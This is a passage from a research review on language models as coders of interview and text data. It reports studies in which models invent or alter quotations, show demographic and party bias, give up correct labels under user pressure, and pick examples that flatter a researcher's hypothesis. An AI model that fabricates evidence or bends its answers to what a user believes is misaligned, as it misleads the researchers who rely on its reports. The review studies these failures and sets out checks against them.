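Three psychology researchers also read eight of the interviews in full and checked the models' summaries of them. The models had not been told the speakers' race or gender. The researchers found racial stereotypes in 21% of the summaries of Black speakers from two of the models, 8% of those from the third, and none of the summaries of white speakers. They found gender stereotypes more often in summaries of men than of women. Eight interviews are too few for reliable rates, and the researchers agreed only moderately with each other.

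Omissions of painful subjects may matter more to interviewers. The summaries repeatedly left out a brother's death, and one omitted a woman's long account of being molested as a child. Checking the labels would not find this kind of error, because the passage is absent from the summary.

### Human coders on the same tasks

People show many of the same biases. The Austrian experiment copied one that Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had run with ten human coders in 2018. The human coders also judged statements more positively under the Greens' name and more negatively under the Freedom Party's, but the names of the two centrist parties had no effect on them. The models reacted to all four names, and more strongly.

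Vallejo Vera and Driggers also found that when the Social Democrats' name was added, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative. Human coders changed similar shares in each direction, so their changes largely cancelled out.

Human annotators also show bias on dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues of widely used hate-speech data. Models trained on the human labels in that data were up to twice as likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. Annotators were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive once they knew its likely dialect. A line about dialect in the coding instructions may therefore reduce this bias in people, but the party experiment shows that instructions do not always work on models.

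How people label also depends on who they are. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 136,000 labels from some 8,500 people. The researchers examined 1,950 pairings of an annotator's characteristic with a target's, such as young adults labelling posts that attack blind people. In 46% of the pairings, annotators with the characteristic labelled the posts differently from other annotators. When Solar, a model with about 10 billion parameters, labelled the same posts while playing annotators with the same characteristics, only 3.3% of the pairings showed a difference.

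Telling Solar to play someone else hardly changed its labels, but this does not make it less biased than people, because a model can have the same bias in every role. A varied team of annotators has an advantage over a single model because the annotators' biases partly offset each other, while the model applies its own to every text.

Annotators' backgrounds also matter less than the text does. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that Black annotators' odds of labelling a tweet "sexist" were 5.5 times those of white annotators. Yet annotators' demographics and unexplained variation together accounted for only 8% of the variance in the labels.

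Models also do not clearly agree with one group of annotators more than others. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports 21 tests of whether a model disagreed more with some groups than with others, and none was significant after correction. In the dataset with the largest gap, the model disagreed with 38% of Black evaluators' labels and 23% to 30% of labels from other ethnic groups.

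### Where the errors come from

Developers first train a model on text, then adjust it using people's choices between possible answers (preference training) and teach it to avoid harmful or discriminatory output (safety training). Any of these stages could produce the errors.

The dialect effect most likely comes from the training text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove it. All 19 models Törnberg tested, from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China, rated the dialect as less professional, which suggests a shared cause. Training text could also explain the party effect, since a model trained on text that often mentions the Freedom Party alongside hostility to immigration will associate the two.

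Preference training can add to the problem. It often relies on a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices how to score a language model's answers. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American English than on standard English, and often gave text in the dialect lower scores.

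The hiring results are the clearest sign of later training. Employers in field experiments call back applicants with minority names less often, so a model that only copied social patterns would rate those names lower. In Törnberg's study, the models rated Black and Arab names higher but dialect speakers much lower. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that auditors most often test for and left the less visible one in place. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes the same pattern in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose responses were positive about African Americans when a prompt named their race and negative when only the dialect implied it.

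None of these results isolates the effect of a single stage of training. That would require comparing one model before and after each stage, and Kotte's three models differ in their training text, preference training and underlying design. The refugee study includes one such pair, the base and chat versions of Llama 2. Their F1 scores were nearly equal and both marked most codes too often, so chat training neither caused nor fixed the over-marking there. But both versions were poor at the task, and stronger models may behave differently.

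These experiments also don't show whether language affects the errors. The Austrian statements were in German and the refugee interviews in English translation, but neither study compared the same texts in two languages.

Researchers can sometimes reduce the errors without knowing their cause. When Chatterjee trained GPT-4o-mini further on labelled articles, the inflated effects often moved back towards those from the human labels.

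## Do models invent quotations when they analyse interviews?

The labelling errors so far concerned passages that exist, but a model can also quote words that nobody said.

A language model writes quotations the way it writes any other text, choosing each word according to how probable it is given the text it has received. If that text includes the relevant passage, the most probable next word is usually the next one in the passage, so the model copies it. If the passage is missing, the model can still write a plausible sentence in an interviewee's voice and put quotation marks around it. Passages can easily be missing, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a chat product may give the model only parts of a long file without telling the user.

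Models can also base invented content on the prompt. For *Deductively coding psychosocial autopsy interview data*, Balt, Salmi and colleagues (2025) had Meta's Llama 3 summarise 38 Dutch interviews with people who had lost someone to suicide. At least 16 of its 1,254 summaries (1.3%) were factually wrong or described things that were not in the interviews. The invented content often had the same sentence structure as the examples in the prompt.

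### Invented, altered, misused and unrepresentative quotations

An invented quotation has no source in the data. In an analysis of interviews about health policy after Brexit, Microsoft Copilot quoted someone as calling workforce immigration "an existential issue, especially for Scotland". The researchers who checked the quotation found no statement it might have come from.

An altered quotation has a source but changes its wording. Some changes are harmless, such as removing an "um". Others add content, and people make these changes as well as models. For example, in a published study of Indian health workers during the Covid-19 pandemic, one quotation lists "cleaning used masks" among the precautions, but the matching passage in the transcript does not mention it.

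A real quotation may not support the claim it accompanies. *Multimorbidity and AI-enabled health and social care* describes a participant who said, "you can only move forward, can't you?" A model interpreted this as "quiet resignation". After reading more of the transcript, the researchers decided this overstated the emotion and dropped the interpretation.

Quotations can also be accurate and relevant but come from only a few interviewees or the first few pages. Readers may then mistake those few people's views for the views of the whole group.

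### Copilot on five published datasets

Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) report the highest rate of invented quotations, in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*. They searched for thematic analyses of health topics from before 2022 with published datasets, and found five. In September 2024 they uploaded each dataset to Copilot with a single zero-shot prompt, meaning one without worked examples. They asked for every stage of a thematic analysis and a report of at most 800 words, with four to eight themes, the number of participants behind each theme, and supporting quotations.

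The researchers then searched the data for every quotation in Copilot's reports and in the original articles, first for the whole quotation, then for three-word strings and key words. If they found no similar sentence or part of a sentence, they counted the quotation as fabricated.

| Average over five datasets | Copilot | Published human analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36.0% | 79.1% |
| Altered, same message | 6.5% | 6.2% |
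| Fabricated | 57.5% | 14.8% |

Copilot fabricated 33 of the 58 quotations it supplied. It also took most of its themes and quotations from the first two or three pages, although some datasets had more than 150.

The fabrication rate varied greatly between datasets, with a standard deviation of 44.5 percentage points, a figure the article's text at one point mistakenly gives as the fabrication rate itself. In one dataset, all 14 of Copilot's quotations were correct. With only five datasets and this much variation, a 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 2% to 100%. The study therefore shows that Copilot could invent most of its quotations, but not how often it usually did. Jowsey and colleagues ran the prompt three times on each dataset but assessed only the first output.

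The human figure of 14.8% is probably too high, because one research team had published only 15 of its 54 transcripts and any quotation from the other 39 counted as fabricated. Jowsey and colleagues acknowledge this problem. But they also failed to find some quotations from the study of Indian health workers, even though its full dataset was available, and the researchers who ran that study did not answer their enquiry.

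In *Correction* (November 2025), Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues replaced three supplementary files: the list of quotations, the comparison of the thematic analyses, and a figure showing the accuracy of the quotations. They call the earlier versions incorrect but don't explain what was wrong. They announce no change to the article's text or main tables, so the published averages are still 57.5% and 14.8%.

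### The same interviews, one at a time

De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, blames the design of the Copilot study for its results. He objects that the researchers uploaded too much text at once, asked for every stage of the analysis in one prompt, and judged the first result without trying to improve it. De Paoli develops software for analysing interviews with language models, so he has an interest in showing that this approach can work.

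He reanalysed one of the five datasets, in which 12 parents with traits of borderline personality disorder and 21 practitioners talked about parenting. Of the eight quotations Copilot had given from this dataset, seven were fabricated and one was altered. In the original article, 57 of 60 quotations were verbatim and three were altered.

De Paoli used a program to send interviews to OpenAI's GPT-4o through its API, one at a time. The program asked only for initial codes, each with a quotation, and separate prompts later grouped the codes into themes. The model returned 273 quotations. De Paoli checked 21 and found all 21 in the data.

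In four of the 21, however, the model had left words out. He gives a similar example, in which a practitioner says that "there's never any childcare or school holidays or whatever" and, after a few more words, "we need to be able to provide". The model joined "never any childcare" to "we need to be able to provide" without marking the gap. Jowsey and colleagues would probably have counted such quotations as altered.

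Finding no inventions in a sample of 21 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. Even 13% is far below Copilot's seven out of eight. Newer technology is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024, four months before the Copilot tests.

Copilot also did better when Lund-Tonnesen, Vahr Lauridsen and Rosenberg (2025), in *Evaluating Microsoft Copilot in Qualitative Health Research*, gave it six interviews and a named method of content analysis. It selected much the same passages as the manual analysis, although its interpretations were less nuanced.

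### A focus group with newer models

In *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in October 2025. They used ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT, a set of prompts that makes ChatGPT work as a qualitative coder. They analysed a 12,172-word transcript of one focus group, in which seven people with long-term health conditions discussed a proposed AI tool for encouraging exercise. The transcript was divided into numbered segments, and each code needed a verbatim quotation and a segment number.

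A researcher then checked every segment that the models gave as evidence:

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4 Sonnet | QualiGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments given as evidence | 34 | 79 | 55 |
| Full match | 31 | 71 | 45 |
| Partial match | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| No match | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Words of a facilitator | 1 | 8 | 5 |

The strict hallucination rate, which counts only the "no match" row, averaged 1.2% across the three systems. The comprehensive error rate, which adds partial matches and facilitators' words, averaged 12.4%. "No match" covers both evidence absent from the transcript and evidence that does not support the code, so QualiGPT's two cases may not be invented quotations.

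Most of the errors came from treating the facilitators' words as evidence, although the transcript labelled them clearly and the instructions excluded them. Because the facilitators had presented the AI tool to the group, counting their words could make AI look more important to the participants than it was. The models' themes did feature AI more than the human analysts' themes did, sometimes based on remarks that had little to do with it, but Hill and colleagues did not test whether the facilitators' words were the cause.

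In a separate deductive task, the models and two blinded human analysts applied ten codes to the same transcript. The models agreed with an expert panel on 93.5% of decisions and the analysts on 92.7%, but Cohen's kappa averaged a low 0.34 for both. The codes were rare, and the models found only 30% of the cases the panel marked, while the analysts found 34%.

### Why the rates differ so much

Deiner, Honcharov and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Enable Inductive Thematic Analysis*, gave GPT-4 and two early versions of Claude 768 Twitter posts about vaccination, all in a single prompt. They asked for five themes with example posts, then checked whether the examples were among the 768. Of 60 examples, 47 were identical to a real post, 11 were nearly identical, and two were invented ("phantom posts"), both by the older Claude model.

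| | Input | Counted as invented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deiner and colleagues | 768 short posts in one prompt | No obviously similar post | 2 of 60 |
| Jowsey and colleagues | A whole dataset in one upload | No similar sentence, whole or in part | 33 of 58 |
| De Paoli | One interview at a time | Not found in the data | 0 of 21 |
| Hill and colleagues | One focus group | Absent, or does not support the code | 2 of 168 |

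The difference in results may depend mostly on whether the model received the passages it was supposed to quote. Deiner and colleagues chose models for the Twitter test that could take in all 768 posts at once, and short numbered posts are easy to copy. Copilot's reliance on the first pages is also consistent with missing passages being the main problem. The model's age cannot fully explain the difference, because the models in the Twitter test were older than the Copilot version that Jowsey and colleagues used. The use of a single prompt cannot fully explain it either, because the Twitter test also used one. None of the four studies directly tested the effect of missing passages, which would require giving one model the same interviews with the same prompt, first separately and then in one long file.

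The prompts may also have contributed. Jowsey and colleagues asked for a complete 800-word report, which favours short, tidy quotations. Hill and colleagues asked for a segment number with each quotation, so the model had to link it to a place in the transcript.

The definitions differ too, but not enough to account for the gap. Jowsey and colleagues were fairly lenient and did not count a reworded quotation as fabricated if its message was the same. A stricter definition would have made Copilot's result worse.

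A model may not use all the text it receives. Deiner and colleagues print one of GPT-4's outputs in full. The posts were numbered up to 768, but all ten examples in that output have post numbers of 101 or lower. Each example is identical to a real post.

### Models from 2026

Tests have found that newer models copy quotations loosely more often than they invent them. The test closest to social research is in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026). Models drafted education plans for pupils from ten parent-teacher interviews, and a program checked whether the parents' quotations appeared word for word in the transcripts. The share that did was 95.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 94.4% for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 40.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. When the program ignored punctuation, the share for both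 GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash rose to 59.4%.

The prompt asked for concerns in the parents' own words but did not say that quotations had to be verbatim. Some of the mismatches may therefore be paraphrases, so the low figures don't mean that GPT-5.4 invented half of its quotations. *VetScore* (2026) tested answers to veterinary questions and found that 80% of GPT-5.4's excerpts matched the source documents exactly, rising to 95% when ellipses and similar differences were allowed. The exact-match rate was 93% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42% for the small model Mistral Small 4. Most excerpts without a match differed only in formatting or were faithful paraphrases.

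Explicitly instructing models to quote verbatim may help. *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials* first gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 a prompt that allowed paraphrases. This made the quotations hard to check, so the study revised the prompt to require verbatim ones.

### Checking quotations by text search

Invented quotations are among the easiest model errors to find, because a short program can search the transcript for each quotation. The program should ignore minor differences, such as capitalisation, extra spaces and curly versus straight quotation marks. If a quotation contains an ellipsis, the program can search for the parts on either side separately. If it still can't find a quotation, it can show the most similar passage so that a person can decide whether the quotation was altered or invented.

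This check is quick enough to apply to every quotation, which is much safer than checking a few. Dhanoa, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Analysis of Qualitative Data*, merged 23 transcripts into one file for Copilot and made about five random checks that its quotations came from the right participants. If one quotation in five had been misattributed, five checks would have found no errors about a third of the time. Copilot's participant numbers and frequency counts did change when the researchers repeated the same prompt on the same data.

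Exact search also flags acceptable edits, so researchers need to decide which changes they allow. *RAELM* (2026), an interview study that used Claude Opus 5 to cross-check its coding, reports removing only filler words and false starts. It marked omissions with an ellipsis and inserted words with square brackets, and linked every finding to an extract and a participant.

Researchers can also prevent altered wording altogether by numbering the passages, asking the model only for the number, and having a program copy the passage from the transcript. The model may still choose the wrong passage.

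### What text search misses

Searching the transcript for a quotation can confirm that the words are there, but not that they mean what the researcher claims. Suppose a refugee parent says, "My brother thinks I want him to be a hafiz, but I want him to be a doctor." A model could quote "I want him to be a hafiz" as evidence of a religious aspiration, and the quotation would pass an exact search. A facilitator's words attributed to the parent would also pass, unless the program checks who is speaking.

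*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether quotations in medical answers supported the claims attached to them. All the quotations had passed a verbatim check, and a DeepSeek model judged whether they supported the claims. For GPT-5.4-mini, 99.5% of the quotation-claim pairs passed a lenient standard, but only 62.4% passed a strict one. The strict rate was 79.0% for GPT-5-mini and 36.2% for GPT-4.1-mini. For two of these three models, long claims were clearly harder to support. GPT-5.4-mini's strict rate was 77% for claims of fewer than 25 words and 52% for those of 35 words or more, perhaps because a single quotation cannot support everything a long sentence asserts.

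Having a second model check whether a quoted passage supports a claim catches only some errors. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested this kind of check on legal citations by replacing the cited page with another page from the same case. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning detected 60% of these swaps and wrongly flagged 13% of the correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 37% and wrongly flagged 4%. The models tended to accept a page on the same topic even when it didn't state the specific point. The same mistake is likely with interviews, because participants in a study usually talk about the same few topics.

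A person therefore has to read each quotation chosen for publication in context, including the question before it and the rest of the answer. This is manageable for a few dozen quotations. Checking quotations does not settle whether models should do interpretive research at all, because that dispute is about more than accuracy.

To detect uneven coverage, the program that locates each quotation can also record the participant and the position in the transcript. A table of quotations per participant would have shown that Copilot was drawing on the first few pages. The researcher can then search the remaining interviews for passages that support or contradict each theme, since a theme from three pages may not hold for the other 150.

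## Do models agree with what the researcher already believes?

Sycophancy adds an error that depends on what the researcher believes, whereas the errors described so far depend on the text, the speaker or the prompt's length and layout. For example, even a genuine quotation can mislead if the model picked it because it suited the researcher's expectations.

### Yielding, praise and withheld criticism

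*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that researchers use "sycophancy" for quite different behaviours. Most (44) studied models that abandon a correct answer in favour of a user's error. Twelve studied praise of the user's abilities, character or work. Only five studied models that put the user's comfort first, for example by avoiding unwelcome feedback.

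In a single coding project, a model might change a correct label because the researcher objects, praise a theme that rests on three remarks, and apply a codebook with two overlapping categories without mentioning the overlap. Only yielding to the objection changes the labels directly, but the praise and withheld criticism can leave the researcher too confident in a weak theme or codebook.

Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The experts generally agreed that subtle shifts towards the user's opinion count as sycophancy, but were divided on softened feedback. Definitions also affect which models look worst. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested in SycEval, which measures whether models yield to factual objections, but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which measures how models respond to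 people seeking personal advice. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) makes a similar distinction for statistical write-ups, between changes in the facts and changes in tone.

### Why models agree

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues showed that five AI assistants shifted their answers towards the view the user expressed. They traced this partly to the human judgements behind preference training, in which raters often favoured answers that matched the user's view. Feedback from users can have the same effect. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable, and attributed the problem partly to giving too much weight to feedback such as thumbs-up ratings.

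*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows mathematically that sycophancy could also arise without any reward for agreement. In the paper's model, a company wants its AI to look as reliable on the user's topic as it is on the tasks the company advertises. Suppose a user expects 30% of refugees to voice religious aspirations, and the AI's best estimate is 40%. An answer of 35% would be sycophantic, because it is closer to the user's belief than the AI's evidence justifies, and an answer of 45% would exaggerate the difference from the user's belief.

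Highly reliable sources have good evidence, so their answers differ more from what the user expected. A less reliable AI can therefore look more reliable by exaggerating. Exaggerating remains the company's best policy if the user checks every answer equally often. But if she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often, the best policy is to make at least some answers sycophantic, because she is less likely to check answers close to what she expected. Cheng and Reshidi's result is purely theoretical, and they did not test whether users check answers this way or whether companies respond to it.

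Checking mainly the surprising labels can bias a researcher's results even if no company trains its models with this in mind. Suppose a model makes 50 errors that favour the hypothesis and 50 that count against it. A researcher rereads 80% of the labels that contradict the hypothesis and 20% of those that support it, and corrects every error she finds. This leaves 10 errors against the hypothesis and 40 in its favour, so she has halved the number of errors but introduced a bias that the original labels didn't have.

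### How often current models give way

In the broadest recent test, *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) sent the same scripted conversations to 60 models between June and September 2026. Each conversation had four messages in which a user pressed for something the model should resist. In one, a user who claims to teach maths insists that 5 × 9 is 54. In another, a user wants a methods paragraph that reports only the five of eight study sites that support their claims. Six language models coded whether each model had held its position or given way.

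Newer models gave way less often. The correlation between giving way and a public index of model capability was −0.64 in the first three conversations and −0.69 in six later ones. Capability and release date rise together, so the test cannot show which of them matters. There were also large differences between developers:

| Share of conversations in which the model gave way | First three | Six later |
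|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8% | 7% |
| Google | 25% | 44% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 38% |
| Meta | 38% | 58% |
| All models | 22% | 34% |

These figures don't show how often models give way in ordinary use, because Parikh chose the six later conversations after models had responded to them differently in a trial. One conversation also accounts for much of the gap between developers. In it, a student plans to leave nursing school in the last semester to run an online shop, and asks the model to be happy for her. Models gave way 83% of the time, often by warning her twice and then apologising for the warnings, a response many people would find reasonable. All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 gave way in this conversation, and seven of them gave way in no other.

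Small open models may abandon correct answers much more often. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that when the user pushed back, a Qwen model changed or dropped 43% of its initially correct trivia answers and a Llama model 51%.

### Disputing a label

Direct tests on coding are hard to find, especially tests of prompts that name the hypothesis. The closest test of disputed labels is Jittham's *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), in which six models from 2024 and 2025 labelled 200 hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Despite the word "agentic" in the title, the models had no tools and only received extra messages after their first answer.

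The models changed 4% to 11% of their labels when the next message asked "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% when the user claimed that the opposite label was right. On average, 19% of all labels went from right to wrong and 6% from wrong to right. The changes also consistently favoured the label "genuine". The models gave it to about 60% of the reviews at first and 71% after the objections, although only half of the reviews were genuine.

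However, the published figures are inconsistent. Changes of this size would lower accuracy by 13 points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3. The study is therefore better evidence that objections make labels less accurate than it is of the size of the effect.

The smaller figure, for "Are you sure?", is a useful comparison because some labels may change even when the user has not indicated a preferred answer. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, point out that changes after such questions could reflect either sycophancy or general instability. The additional changes after an explicit objection are more likely to be sycophantic.

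Telling genuine reviews from fake ones is very hard, and the models were right only 52% to 74% of the time at first. They would probably change their answers less often when the correct label is obvious. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found a similar pattern when it gave gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, an irrelevant number before asking it to estimate a quantity. The number had no effect on general-knowledge questions, but when the quantity was invented, so that the model could not have learned the answer, it more or less repeated the number. If coding works the same way, a researcher's suggestion will affect the model's labels most when passages are ambiguous.

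The main danger in comparing groups is that the researcher disputes one group's labels more than the other's. Suppose a researcher disputes 200 "no" labels among 1,000 refugee passages and none among the hosts' passages. If the model changes a quarter of the disputed labels to "yes", roughly the average rate of change in Jittham's test, the measured share of "yes" labels among refugee passages rises by 5 percentage points, even if every original label was right.

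### Proposing a code

A researcher may also suggest a code before the model has settled on one. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with 40 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food-aid benefits. Four models each wrote a short label for every comment's main argument. Each model then saw all four labels, with its own marked, and could revise its label. A human annotator did the same after seeing the models' labels.

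| Second label for 40 comments | Same idea as own first label | Another labeller's idea | New idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium | 23 | 11 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 5 | 12 |
| Human annotator | 19 | 12 | 9 |

Whenever GPT-5.4 or Gemini revised a label, it adopted an idea it had just been shown. The human revised more often than any of the models, so revising after a suggestion is not in itself a fault. Najera and colleagues did not measure whether the revised labels were better, and they deliberately included many comments on which the models disagreed. The suggestions also came from other models, and a suggestion from the user might influence them more. Llama introduced many new ideas, which suggests that some labels would have changed anyway, but the experiment had no control in which the models relabelled the comments without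 seeing suggestions.

Some researchers have two or more models discuss their codes, as human coding teams do. Agreement after such discussion is weak evidence of accuracy. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) simulated 7,500 discussions in groups of two, three or five models. From round to round, the models' codes became more alike in wording and their language became more assertive, with more words like "clearly" relative to words like "might". The study did not establish that the later codes were more accurate.

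In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had two copies of GPT-4o-mini code texts from education, law, sociology and medicine, then debate the cases on which they differed. They compared the results with reference labels. The copies' agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa, was above 0.85 for every label, but their F1 averaged only 0.68 and fell as low as 0.31. Two copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so high agreement between them doesn't show that their labels are accurate.

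In the same experiment, final labels were slightly more accurate where the coders settled fewer of their disputes and compromised less. But accuracy improved more where fewer conflicting labels remained after the discussion, so the experiment does not show that reaching agreement is itself harmful.

### Telling the model what the study is about

In one small test, Parikh came close to telling a model the hypothesis. Parikh had developed 17 categories by reading 40 transcripts, and asked it to build its own codebook from the same transcripts. With no information about the study, the model arrived at 15 of the 17 categories. In a separate run with a one-sentence description of the study, it arrived at all 17 and proposed others, for a total of 34. With only one run of each kind, the difference could easily be chance. The description could also have helped the model focus on what mattered.

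There is stronger evidence that models use other information they should ignore. In the Austrian experiment by Vallejo Vera and Driggers, a party's name changed how models labelled identical statements. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found a similar effect when models compared two summaries written by the same language model. Labelling one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by an older kind of program shifted 29% to 51% of the judgements in the direction of the labels. A researcher's stated hypothesis could affect models' judgements the same way.

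### When every example fits the hypothesis

Sycophancy can mislead a researcher even when every label and quotation is correct. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how this can happen by modeling a person who reasons perfectly but does not know how the AI chose its examples.

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief. The probability of a hypothesis h after seeing data d is proportional to its earlier probability times the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true:

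p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

The rule gives the right answer if the data come from the world. A sycophantic AI instead selects data that would be typical if the user's hypothesis, h*, were true. The user treats these examples as independent evidence, although the AI chose them based on the hypothesis.

Suppose a researcher thinks that either 60% or 30% of refugee parents voice religious aspirations, considers both equally likely, and mentions the 60% hypothesis to a model. The true share is 30%. She asks for ten typical interviews, and the model picks six with religious aspirations and four without, matching the 60% hypothesis. If she treats them as a random sample, her confidence in that hypothesis should rise from 50% to 87%. After 20 interviews chosen the same way, it should reach 98%. Ten interviews drawn at random would typically include three with religious aspirations, which should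 lower her confidence from 50% to 14%.

Every interview in this example is real, so a text search would find nothing wrong. If another researcher had started from the 30% hypothesis, the model would have made her more confident in that hypothesis instead. Such examples make individuals more certain. But Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over people who pick hypotheses in proportion to their initial beliefs, the examples leave beliefs exactly where they started, so the group gets no closer to the truth.

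They tested this idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was simply that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot running GPT-5.1 their current guess and how confident they were, and received new sequences. Batista and Griffiths varied how the chatbot chose these sequences:

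| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Told to be agreeable | 11.8% | not given |
| Sequences that fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm the participant's guess. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often, and most of those who didn't find it probably at least learned that their guess was wrong.

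The experiment had no group that worked without a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 made people worse at the puzzle than they would have been alone. Dropout was also higher among people given random sequences, 16% of whom gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of people given sequences that fitted their guess. The practical lesson for interview research is to draw examples at random, or ask for cases that contradict a theme, before deciding how common the theme is.

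### Slanted advice can still help

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from an experiment with about 1,500 people in March 2026. Participants faced decisions such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger, or how to estimate a tax bill. They first stated which way they were leaning, then discussed some of the decisions with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o and made the others without a chatbot.

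The chatbots giving advice were 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Yet participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without the chatbot. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that the advice would push people further apart. On tasks with a correct answer, the advice improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

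Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a version of the chatbot instructed to make participants feel confident in their leaning. It was about twice as slanted as the original and brought participants less close together, but it did not leave them further apart than having no chatbot did. Participants found this version less useful and enjoyable, so any preference for agreement has limits.

The results of the two experiments are compatible because the chatbots supplied different things. In the number puzzle, participants depended entirely on the chatbot's choice of examples. In the decision tasks, the chatbot could offer facts, calculations and counterarguments that participants had not considered. A researcher who asks for interviews that illustrate her theory is more like the participants in the number puzzle, while one who asks which statistical method suits her data is more like those in the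 decision tasks.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to be slanted and make allowances for it. Researchers lose this protection when they put thousands of model-generated labels straight into a regression.

### Hiding the hypothesis, neutral wording and fresh sessions

Researchers often hide the purpose of a study from human participants. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) notes that guides to experiments recommend this in certain cases, so that participants don't act as they think the experimenter wants. This precaution may matter less than its frequent use suggests. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Mummolo and Peterson, with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the effects.

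It is unclear whether language models are equally unaffected, but hiding the hypothesis from them takes almost no effort. The prompt must include the codebook and the passage, but it can omit that the researcher expects more religious aspirations among refugees, and often which people are refugees. Leaving this information out is safer than asking the model to disregard it, which did not work in the Austrian party experiment.

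It is not always possible to hide the speaker's group or the study's purpose from a model. A transcript may reveal the group through dialect or place names, and a codebook with a single category shows what the researcher is looking for. Removing context can also make a passage harder to understand, as with political statements whose meaning depends on the speaker's party.

Neutral wording means asking which category applies without suggesting an answer. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the chatbots standard opening messages that differed only in the user's stated leaning, and this shifted the chance of a supporting argument in the reply by 23 percentage points. The chatbots were giving advice, and a yes/no label might shift less. Other changes of wording can also shift labels, even when they don't hint at the researcher's view.

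Using a fresh session for each text prevents an objection to one label from influencing the next. In a long conversation, the model receives all the earlier messages again each time it answers, including the researcher's complaints. Jittham's results make this influence plausible, although that test covered only the disputed label. Instead of objecting to a label, a researcher can revise the codebook and rerun all the texts in new sessions, with any memory feature switched off. The revised rule then applies equally to refugees and hosts. Fresh sessions do not help if each one starts with a prompt that contains the hypothesis.

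The people who code the validation sample should not see the model's labels first. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators often accepted labels that a model had suggested. When the researchers used the resulting labels to evaluate the model, its F1 on some categories rose by as much as 0.56.

Researchers can also test their own set-up for sycophancy by having the model label the same few hundred passages twice in fresh sessions, once with a prompt that states the hypothesis and once with a prompt that states its opposite. If the stated hypothesis has no effect on the labels, any differences should go in both directions about equally often. Even six changed labels would be evidence of sycophancy if all six followed the stated hypothesis, because chance would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time.

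## How much does the finding depend on the choice of model and prompt?

Before a model labels any passages, the researcher must choose the model, the wording of the prompt, whether to include worked examples, and settings such as the temperature. A configuration is one complete set of these choices. Two researchers with the same interviews, codebook and hypothesis can reach different findings just because they used different configurations. Relabelling thousands of texts is cheap, so a researcher who dislikes the first result can easily try another configuration.

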